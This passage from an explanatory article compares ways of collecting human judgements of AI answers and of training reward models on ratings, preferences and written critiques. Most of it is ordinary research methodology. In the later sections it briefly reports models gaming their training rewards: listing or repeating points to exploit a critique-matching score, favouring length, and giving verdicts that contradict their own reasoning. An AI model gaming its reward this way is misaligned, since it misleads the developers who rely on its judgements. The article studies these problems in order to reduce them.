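Hosking and colleagues paid 30p for scoring a pair of answers and 60p for checking a pair for errors. Typical earnings were above £13 an hour for both tasks, so scoring a pair typically took less than about 83 seconds and checking one took less than about 166 seconds. If hourly earnings were similar for the two tasks, checking took about twice as long. This estimate is the closest available substitute for the missing comparison between error marking and direct scoring.

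### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. Annotators did not see these instructions. The researchers themselves checked a subset of the answers to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
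|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The styles rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages seem to come from only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the differences between styles in their column could be due to chance. But the gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers on the ordinary and authoritative answers is too large to be due to chance.

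Asking people to look for errors therefore doesn't protect the data from confident wording. Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The models in this study date from 2023 and current ones make different mistakes, but readers are probably no less inclined to believe a confident writer.

Combining the labels by majority vote may also have hidden some errors. Up to four people checked each answer and the most common verdict counted, so an error that only one person noticed was usually lost. Majority voting works well when annotators' mistakes are random, but it discards the errors that take effort to find. Having a second person check every reported error, as in re-annotation, would keep more of them.

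Annotators had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they typically spent less than three minutes on two answers and a long list of possible errors. Where accuracy is important, a campaign could have them check facts as a separate task and paste in the passage that supports or contradicts each claim, much as the workers who judged web pages had to copy out their evidence. An authoritative tone would then sway annotators less, because they would need to find a source before calling a claim true.

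## Expert panels that score item by item or simply compare

Annotators who look for errors miss many of them, partly because they have to think of what might be wrong. A rubric removes that step by listing in advance what a good answer should contain and avoid. For the kettle answer, it might give two points for a sound method and one for the final rinse, and take one off for irrelevant material. A judge checks each item and adds up the points.

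The completed rubric resembles a critique, because it shows what the answer got right and wrong. It handles omissions better than error marking does, since the missing rinse has its own line. But someone other than the judge chose which faults to look for. If the answer tells the reader to add bleach to the vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas, and the rubric has no line for dangerous advice, the judge has nowhere to record the problem.

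*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a similar case from a Polish legal exam. An AI judge applied the examining committee's criteria to three AI-written judgments and gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

A researcher can instead ask experts which of two answers is better and leave the criteria to them.

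### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers use both item-by-item scoring and simple comparison. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and included drafting questions for jurors and a checklist for a share purchase. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

The researchers needed answers whose quality ranking they knew without using either method. They told the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were uniformly excellent, good or intermediate across six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level.

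The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. Each lawyer alternated between the methods but never used both on the same task.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
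| Comparisons won by the intended better answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

For the rubric, the better answer "wins" if it gets the higher score, and a tie counts as half a win.

Comparing was more accurate and quicker, but the lawyers probably did not read everything. In half the pairs, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, those extra words alone take two and a half minutes. Each answer appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, which saved some reading, but many lawyers must also have skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

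Comparisons can be slow. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of professional work and justified their choices in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts still agreed only 71% of the time.

### Why the two accuracy measures differ so much

The same preferences give a rank correlation of 0.908, close to the maximum of 1, and a win rate of 66.9%, only about 17 points above chance. The win rate counts each judgement separately, whereas the rank correlation first pools the judgements of everyone who did the task.

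About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time. The real results were similar, with the pooled preferences ordering pairs correctly on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels. Pooling helps much less when individual judgements are barely better than chance. At 54.2%, a majority of 17 would be right about 64% of the time, and the pooled rubric scores ordered pairs correctly on only 53% to 60% of tasks.

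Having only three levels exaggerates the difference. Without ties, the rank correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

The rank correlation is therefore the relevant measure for someone who ranks AI models with the help of many lawyers, while the win rate is more relevant to a client who asks one lawyer which of two drafts is better. That client should expect the right answer about two times in three.

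More lawyers would improve the pooled preferences as long as most of them tend to prefer the better answer, whereas more rubric scores would only give a more precise estimate of the order the rubric favours, which may be the wrong one. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels criterion by criterion, both answers got the same number of points about three quarters of the time. In the remaining cases, the better answer got more points only 53% to 57% of the time. The rubrics may have been poor at measuring the qualities the researchers varied, and a different set might have done better.

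### How much of the preference was for length

The intended better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so someone who knew no law and always picked the longer answer would have chosen the intended one much more often than the lawyers did.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same number of words. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

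Suppose that being longer adds $L$ to the excellent answer's win rate, being shorter subtracts the same amount, and its other qualities add $Q$. Then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437,$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. On this assumption, length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 44% to 94%.

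The most serious objection to the result is that much of the lead comparisons had over rubrics may have come from length. With length balanced, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time, not far above the rubric's 54.2%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different sets of pairs and nobody rescored the rewritten answers with the rubric.

A preference for longer legal answers isn't necessarily a bias, since they may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have gained useful analysis as well as words. Experience may also matter, since lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the intended better answer only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or may disagree with the researchers about what makes an answer excellent, but there were only seven of them.

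The same pattern appears outside law. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyses user votes and finds that answers twice as long have a win rate about 10 points higher. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that people comparing clinical answers favoured longer ones, and that the preferred answers tended to score worse on a rubric's safety items, which is a good reason to score safety separately. But scoring with a rubric doesn't always remove the preference for length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges gave longer medical answers higher rubric scores as well as better ranks.

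Written comments can help show who wants more detail. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that length carried the most weight in its participants' ratings of AI answers. In their comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A developer could use such requests to give each person the length they want, which would be hard to do from a handful of preferences.

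### The case for keeping rubrics

Yang and colleagues suggest keeping rubrics and combining them with comparison, for instance by letting experts consult a rubric before they compare answers. A completed rubric shows which requirements each answer met, and someone else can check every entry.

Nagl argues that rubrics should remain the default for exams. German law entitles a candidate to the essential reasons for her grade. A ranking shows only that she did worse than certain other people, and her position could change if she took the exam with a different group. Nagl also cites a German mock exam, marked on an 18-point scale, in which graders' marks were 5.25 points apart without a point scheme and 2.94 apart with one. Closer agreement doesn't make the marks right, though.

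Nagl also objects to how the legal study varied quality. Its prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, so a general impression was enough to tell the answers apart. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics exist to record those differences. Yang and colleagues also tested answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. The AI judge GPT-5.4 still did better by comparing, at 58% against 45%, but no lawyers judged these answers.

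### Paintings judged both ways

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 works, with five specialists for each of three genres. Each specialist first rated every painting in their genre from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as brush technique and composition. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same aspects.

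| | Ratings | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between specialists' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Agreement on the same pairs (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Total time | About 7 hours | About 108 hours |

Kendall's W is 1 when everyone produces the same ranking. It gives comparisons an advantage here because each painting's place in a specialist's ranking was based on about 24 comparisons, or on a single rating. The kappa is fairer because the researchers used the ratings to infer which painting in each pair was better, then measured agreement on those choices. The specialists still agreed more when comparing, though perhaps partly because they already knew the paintings by the time they compared them.

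The difference in time does not really contradict the legal study, because the lawyers had far fewer pairs to compare. Three answers form three pairs, so the lawyers made as many comparisons as they would have given scores. Fifty paintings form 1,225 pairs, and comparing even half of them took the specialists about 15 times as long as rating every painting.

Rating took three specialists less than an hour and a half in total, while comparing took one specialist more than seven hours, so a researcher could collect many more ratings in the same time. The average ratings of three specialists correlated at 0.910 with those of all five, and one specialist's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's comparisons. Three specialists make up more of the panel than one does, which raises their correlation, but these figures give little reason to prefer comparisons when time is short.

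Comparisons only rank the paintings, so Zhao and colleagues mapped that ranking onto the scale from 1 to 5 using paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on.

### Equal agreement on different things

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) found no such advantage for comparisons. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers. Two people judged each pair, once by rating the answers separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them.

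The experts agreed with each other about equally well in both formats. The weighted kappa was 0.38 for preferences derived from their ratings and 0.40 for direct choices. Yet the preference implied by an expert's ratings exactly matched her direct choice only 60% of the time. The pairs that caused strong disagreement were also mostly different in the two formats.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and preferences measure related but different things. If so, a researcher can't choose between them on agreement alone, because each could reliably measure a different quality. A simpler explanation is that people are inconsistent. No annotator did the same task twice, so we don't know how often they would have changed their answers even if the format had stayed the same.

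The strength and direction of the preferences had a correlation of 0.55 with the differences in ratings, well below the 0.90 in Wang and colleagues' study, where annotators gave both judgements in one sitting.

### Choosing a favourite, then criticising it

Experts can also compare answers and criticise them in the same task. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that annotators agreed more when they marked errors in two translations side by side than when they only chose the better one.

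*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) describes a lighter procedure used at Microsoft. A finance professional reads three chatbot answers to a question about a company, such as its average profit margin over five years. She picks her favourite for content, for format and overall, then writes what she liked about it and what would make it better. In two rounds, 411 professionals gave 3,853 such responses to 520 questions. Each was assigned ten questions with a limit of five minutes per question, and the full set took roughly 20 to 30 minutes.

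Ling and colleagues tried several versions of the questions. In the first round, they asked for comments only on the overall favourite. In the second, they asked separately about content, format and overall quality, which made the comments easier to analyse. They also tried asking for comments on every answer, but don't report how this affected the feedback.

In a later survey, people scored each answer from 1 to 10 as well as choosing a favourite. Five questions took a median of 21 minutes, or about four minutes each, compared with two to three minutes when people only chose and commented. Ling and colleagues conclude that scoring takes longer. That seems likely, although this survey also asked how much more work the favourite needed, which may have added time.

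The quick comments often gave little detail. Suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, 9.5% were blank, and another 23% contained five words or fewer. In the first round, the most common requests were for clearer headings (20% of responses) and summaries or tables (18%). Because people commented only on their favourite answer, serious faults in the other two mostly went unrecorded.

To find out whether the comments were useful, Ling and colleagues had an AI model revise the winning answers in two ways, one using the written comments and the other using only the votes. A hundred new professionals then scored the results for the 50 questions with the clearest favourites, without knowing which version was which.

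| Version | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original favourite | 6.87 |
| Revised using comments | 7.33 |
| Revised using votes alone | 7.29 |

Both revisions beat the original. The researchers had expected the comments to help more than the votes, but found no significant difference. The comparison may understate the value of the comments, because the instructions for the votes-only version told the model to add outside knowledge and good practice throughout, which could have made up for the missing advice. Giving the model identical instructions, with and without the comments, would show what the comments contribute.

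One visible weakness of the comments was that only 6% of first-round responses asked for a shorter answer, perhaps because people asked how to improve something they like tend to think of additions. For one question, the model using votes cut a rambling 1,643-word answer to 478 words, while the version based on comments kept much of the irrelevant material.

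## What reward models learn from ratings, preferences and written critiques

At Microsoft, a model used the finance professionals' comments to revise one answer at a time, and the comments helped no more than votes did. Developers more often use people's judgements to train a reward model. Written critiques might be more valuable for this, because a reward model that has learned why people prefer an answer should score unfamiliar answers more accurately. A 2024 test did not support this idea, but studies from 2025 and 2026 used critiques differently and found gains.

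### Three kinds of data on the same answers

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built HelpSteer2-Preference to compare types of data fairly. Annotators gave the ratings and preferences described earlier and also justified each preference in writing, typically in about 100 words. All three kinds of data cover the same answers, so no reward model had the advantage of easier examples.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on the data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons that each have an accepted better answer.

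| Training data | What the model does | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Compares two answers | 84.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings | Scores one answer | 93.0 |
| Preferences without their strength | Scores one answer | 91.5 |
| Preferences scaled by strength | Scores one answer | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then scaled preferences | Scores one answer | 93.7 |
| The same, with a further adjustment | Scores one answer | 94.1 |
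| Preference labels | Names the better of two answers | 90.0 |
| Justifications | Explains, then names the better of two answers | 88.1 |

"Scaled" means that training multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry penalty by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". If the preferred answer scores 1 point lower than the other, the penalty is 1.31 for a slight preference and 3.94 for a strong one. The "further adjustment" moves the model's weights further in the direction that preference training had already moved them.

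Ratings and scaled preferences did about equally well. The 0.3-point gap means little, partly because the researchers tested several saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the best one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it, since leaving out the strength of preferences lowered the score by 1.2 points. The similar scores are unsurprising because the annotators' preferences closely followed their ratings.

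Ratings have a practical advantage that RewardBench doesn't measure. A model trained on them gives scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 2. The best combined model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same request.

### What the filtering removed

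Filtering made the training data look far more consistent than the annotators were, raising agreement between them (weighted kappa) from 0.489 to 0.878. The researchers kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair of answers. If five annotators gave −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the researchers would keep 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The dataset would then show that the second answer is better, but not that two of the five annotators clearly preferred the first.

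They also dropped 10% of tasks for wide disagreement and 22% of samples because the average rounded to zero. Annotators could not choose a tie, so many of these zeros came from split votes. For example, −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the task was dropped even though two of the three annotators preferred the first answer.

A reward model trained on the rest rarely learns that people disagree. RewardBench can't reveal this problem, because it counts one answer in every pair as correct. A better check would test whether the model gives similar scores to two answers when people are known to be split between them.

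Some of the agreement also came from the instructions, which required annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. When they agreed on such a pair, they may just have been following the rule.

### Why justifications lowered the score

Wang and colleagues give two explanations for the poor results with justifications. The first is that comparing two answers is harder than scoring one, because the model has to judge both and then decide which is better. This could explain why both comparing models did worse than the scoring models, but not why justifications did worse than labels. To explain that, the researchers suggest that a model learns why people prefer an answer more effectively by working it out for itself than by learning from their explanations.

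They add that they had only about 6,600 general tasks with free-form justifications, and that a larger or more structured dataset could change the conclusion. The results by category support this caution.

| | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Justifications | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |

The largest loss was in maths and code. Justifications did slightly better in hard chat, where the model has to tell a great answer from a good one. Wang and colleagues consider this category the closest to their training data, and they suspect that reasons written about general requests don't transfer well to specialised subjects. Including up to three people's justifications for each task instead of one raised the hard-chat score from 71.7 to 82.2, so different people's reasons seem to add information.

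Many of the justifications may not have been very informative, and a model learns little about judging answers by learning to write uninformative ones. Annotators received little guidance on how to write justifications, and one of the examples they saw says only that the two answers take slightly different angles and that one could be considered better for its additional information.

The reasons annotators give may not be their real ones either. An AI model classified 61% of justifications as discussing correctness or completeness, and only 6% as discussing style, such as friendliness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators focused on substance. But people may also choose an answer for its style and then look for a more respectable reason, much as the shoppers in the supermarket study explained their preference for a jam they had just rejected.

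### How HelpSteer3 collected critiques

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection from the same company. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries wrote critiques of chatbot answers to general, scientific, programming and multilingual requests. Three to five people worked on each task. Those assigned scientific or programming tasks needed a relevant degree or work experience. Annotators could look facts up online but were not allowed to use language models.

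Each critique had to contain 50 to 250 words and begin by rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Annotators saw two answers to each request and could review both before finalising their critiques. The researchers say this discouraged harsh verdicts on minor faults.

The critiques average 438 characters, or nearly 90 words. Critiques of code are longer, at 519 characters, probably because annotators could point to specific faults in a program.

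Separate annotators then edited the answers, using critiques from the three people whose verdicts agreed most. The researchers left out answers that most people had called perfect, which needed no editing, and those most had called not helpful at all, which needed rewriting from scratch. Using different people as editors shows whether someone other than the critic can act on a critique. At first, though, many editors ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought were needed. These edits tended to shorten the answers, perhaps because deleting is easier than writing. The researchers had these tasks redone and used the bad edits to show the model what to avoid.

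### What the critiques added to edited answers

Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer3 critiques to train one model to write feedback and another to edit answers based on that feedback. The feedback model wrote ten critiques of each new answer. The researchers discarded any that called the answer perfect and passed at most three of the rest to the editing model.

To find out what the critiques contributed, the researchers also trained an editing model on the same edits without the critiques. AI models judged the results on one set of easy requests and one set of hard ones.

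| | Easy requests (AlpacaEval) | Hard requests (Arena Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without critiques | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Edited with critiques | 64.4 | 86.4 |

Critiques seemed to help with hard requests and hinder with easy ones, but the confidence intervals of the two editing models overlap on both tests. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that hard requests need more targeted advice.

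The researchers reached the study's best score on hard requests, 92.7, by generating many drafts and critiques for each request and having another model select the best result, so the score does not measure the value of critiques alone. In a small test of a scaled-up version of this system, people preferred its answer over the original for 16 requests, preferred the original for 7 and rated the two about the same for 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

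### Turning critiques into yes-or-no criteria

HelpSteer3's critiques have also been used to train reward models. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had an AI model read each critique and list the qualities it mentioned, with a yes or no for whether the answer had each one and a supporting quotation. The model might extract "yes" for accuracy and "no" for conciseness from "The steps work, but the chemistry delays them". They then trained a reward model to predict the yes or no from the request, the answer and the quality.

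The researchers' strictest filter by far kept a quality only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something similar. The AI model had extracted about 1.2 million qualities, and around 100,000 remained, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. The filter removes one person's odd opinions, but it also removes faults that only the most careful reader noticed. When the researchers loosened it to keep 95,000 merged qualities, the reward model did worse, so many of the additional ones were probably noise.

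The next table compares reward models on two tests that mainly concern correctness. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted.

| Training data | Quality the model checks in the test | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard comparisons only | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | None | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Opening verdicts of the critiques | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
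| All extracted qualities | Always accuracy | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| All extracted qualities | Chosen for each category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

The scores in the last row depend on the researchers telling the model which quality matters for each category of question. When the model always checked accuracy, it did slightly worse on JudgeBench than a model trained only on the critiques' opening verdicts. A stronger model trained on preferences also beat it on JudgeBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a JudgeBench score of 73.7% for a reward model trained on a related set of more than 40,000 samples.

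The hard comparisons provide better evidence for critiques. Even when it always checked accuracy, the model trained on extracted qualities beat the one trained on preferences by more than 15 points. It was about 4 points worse on easy comparisons, where the better answer also looks more impressive. The model trained on preferences seems to have learned to reward length and formatting, which helps only when the better answer has more of both. But the results may also depend on which quality a model is asked to check, since attractive formatting has less to do with accuracy than with helpfulness.

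### Right choices with wrong reasons

Many newer reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding only correct choices. A model that guesses will be right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique it wrote.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with the human ones in HelpSteer3 to measure how often a model chooses correctly but gives a flawed critique. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 26.10% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a small model trained specifically as a judge. Models rarely reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, because such problems have many possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

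One of the paper's examples compares two explanations of the French Revolution. A human critic objected to historical errors in the second explanation. The model also preferred the first, but it called both factually correct and praised the first for its structure. If the second had been better organised than the first, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong choice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled a critique "flawed" if its main points did not sufficiently match a person's. A critique could therefore be labelled flawed even if it found a real error that the person had missed. This may be fairly common, because the *RLBFF* filter suggests that people criticising the same answer often raise different points. So the percentages probably overstate how often the models' reasons were bad.

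In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem using another measure. They had GPT-5 split the human critiques into separate points and remove vague ones. Models then listed five reasons for each choice, and another AI model checked how many of the human points those reasons covered. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini covered almost 50% fewer of the human points.

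In one case, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer. o3 identified that the other answer broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the right one for its emojis and for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading.

Even the best models covered only about 40% of the points in the human critiques. Full coverage was sometimes impossible, because some critiques contained seven points and the models could list only five reasons.

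### Rewarding a model for its reasons

Both 2026 papers use human critiques as a marking key for the model's own. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda P & \text{if the choice is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the model's main points match the human ones well enough and 0 if they don't, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the reasons count. To measure the match, GPT-5 mini identifies the main points in both critiques and calculates an F1 score. This score combines precision, the share of the model's points that match a human point, with recall, the share of human points that the model found:

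$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a person criticises the kettle answer for including a chemistry lesson and leaving out the rinse. A model that makes both points and one irrelevant point has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.8. Because this is above the required 0.5, the model earns the bonus if it also chose correctly. A model that makes three points, only one of which matches the person's two, scores 0.4 and earns no bonus.

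The model writes eight critiques of the same pair, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight lead to the right choice, a reward based only on the choice is 1 for each, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The bonus gives well-argued critiques a higher reward, so training can still favour them.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* instead multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the choice. A right choice supported entirely by wrong reasons therefore gets 0, whereas the other formula gives it 1. The score for the reasons is also higher for models that put the matching points first.

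Both papers trained otherwise identical models with and without a reward for reasons.

| Study and model | Rewarded for choice only | Rewarded for choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 7 billion parameters, seven tests | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 14 billion parameters, two tests | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 30 billion parameters, two tests | 80.3 | 84.6 |

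The first row gives averages of the paper's seven individual results, which put the gain for the model rewarded for reasons at 1.9 points. The paper reports an average of 64.8 for that model, which would make the gain 3.2 points. The model improved on all seven tests.

Rewarding a model only for choosing the better answer can make its reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, this reduced the share of human annotators' points that the model's reasons covered from 25% to 21%. It also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons as well raised coverage to 37%, though some of that improvement is unsurprising because the researchers measured what they had trained the model to do. On creative writing judged by different annotators, coverage fell from 24% to 17% with choice-only training and rose only to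 25% when reasons were also rewarded, so the reward for reasons mostly prevented a decline.

Chatbots trained with these reward models also did better. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the critique-based reward model in 52% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39%. The preferred chatbot gave shorter answers, so the judges weren't simply favouring length. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a gain from 62% to 69% on creative writing and one from 19% to 21% on hard requests, though the second is within the margin of error.

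### How reliable is the comparison of critiques?

The first of these methods depends on GPT-5 mini to judge whether two critiques make the same points. To test this, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini compared these with the human critiques and reached the right verdict on 42 (85.71%). With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

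Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time without the human critiques and 92% of the time with them. GPT-5 mini was right only 49% of the time without them. This is some of the clearest evidence for the value of human critiques, because the models judged the same 49 cases each time.

Models also exploited the comparison. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the model listed as many faults as it could, and its test results got worse. F1 discourages this by penalising points that don't match, but during long training runs the model learned to repeat points. The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

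Rewarding the reasons without the choice also failed. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. In the other paper, giving the bonus even when the choice was wrong reduced accuracy.

### Why critiques helped in 2026 but not in 2024

The most important difference is probably that the 2024 model was trained to reproduce the justifications word for word. Each justification is about 100 words long, and only a few of those words indicate which answer is better, so most of the training went into predicting how annotators phrase things. The 2026 models could use their own wording and earned the bonus for making the same points as the human critique. Padding in the critique didn't matter as long as the comparing model recognised it as padding.

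The 2024 comparison also differed in that it used a model that learned only to name the better answer. In 2026, both models wrote critiques before choosing, and the researchers varied only whether training rewarded the quality of those critiques. The later results show that rewarding good reasons improves a model that gives reasons, but not that such a model always beats one trained to give a score. In the seven-test study, several scoring models of about 8 billion parameters outperformed the 7-billion-parameter model trained with critiques, although the scoring models had different starting models and training data.

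The 2026 researchers also had better data. HelpSteer3 has several times as many tasks as HelpSteer2-Preference, covers code and science, and has critiques that had to be at least 50 words long. The models trained on it could already reason at length before answering.

These changes were made together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Two experiments could separate their effects: applying the 2026 method to the 2024 justifications, and training a newer model to imitate HelpSteer3's critiques word for word. If the older justifications helped when used with the 2026 method, the training method would be the main reason for the difference; otherwise, the quality or quantity of the justifications would be more likely.

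### Training on feedback written by another model

A reward model turns a critique into a score, and the chatbot learns only from that score. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the chatbot learn more directly from the critique. Their feedback came from a model rather than people: a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 criticised the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

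The small model answers a question, reads the critique and tries again. Simply rewarding both attempts mostly taught it to use feedback, and its first attempts improved little. This is a problem because users want a good answer straight away. Song and colleagues therefore tried two other methods:

- **Self-distillation** trains the model to give its improved second answer when it sees only the original question.
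- **Feedback modelling** trains the model to predict the critique of its answer, alongside the usual training on rewards.

The table shows the quality of first attempts, with no feedback available.

| | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Mathematics (MATH500, trained on DAPO) | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Story writing (LitBench, out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

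The gains were large on puzzles and small in mathematics. Self-distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with only a statement of whether the previous answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered.

But the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may have come from knowledge that the larger model passed on. Human critics might help less on a logic puzzle and more on a story. The experiment shows that a model can learn from good written feedback, but someone would need to repeat it with human critiques to find out whether people can supply feedback of the same quality at a reasonable price.

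### What critiques cost to collect

None of these papers gives a price per human critique. Both HelpSteer papers describe how the contractors set fair pay, but not how much they paid. HelpSteer2-Preference collected ratings, preferences and justifications together, so it can't show how much time the justifications added.

HelpSteer3 has critiques of 81,642 answers, with up to three per answer after filtering. Typing them all at 40 words a minute would take about 9,000 hours. Reading the answers, checking facts and writing the critiques that the filters removed would add considerably to this.

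*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* argues that asking for separate, evidence-based points adds no burden if annotators already have to explain their choices. That may be true, but the explanations still take effort. Disagreements increase the effort needed for each usable example. For the paper's creative-writing test, three people annotated each of 350 examples, and the researchers kept only the 207 on which they agreed.

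A developer may not need a human critique for every pair. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained an additional model to predict how well the reward model's critique would match a human one, and used these predictions where no human critique existed. In an experiment on HelpSteer3, this method with human critiques for half the data worked about as well as using human critiques for all of it. The additional model had to keep learning during training, because its predictions became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. Without the predictions, rewarding reasons on the half with human critiques and only choices on the other half did worse than ignoring the critiques.

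In the paper's main experiment, 22% of about 164,000 pairs had human critiques. If a critique takes three times as long as a preference, as an earlier finding suggests, collecting this mix would take 44% more annotation time than collecting preferences alone. Collecting critiques for every pair would take 200% more. Comparing and predicting critiques also made each training step 26% longer for the smaller model and 17% longer for the larger one.

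A developer could spend the same money on 44% more preferences, or on more annotators for each pair. None of these studies tested whether that would also improve the reward model by 1.9 points.
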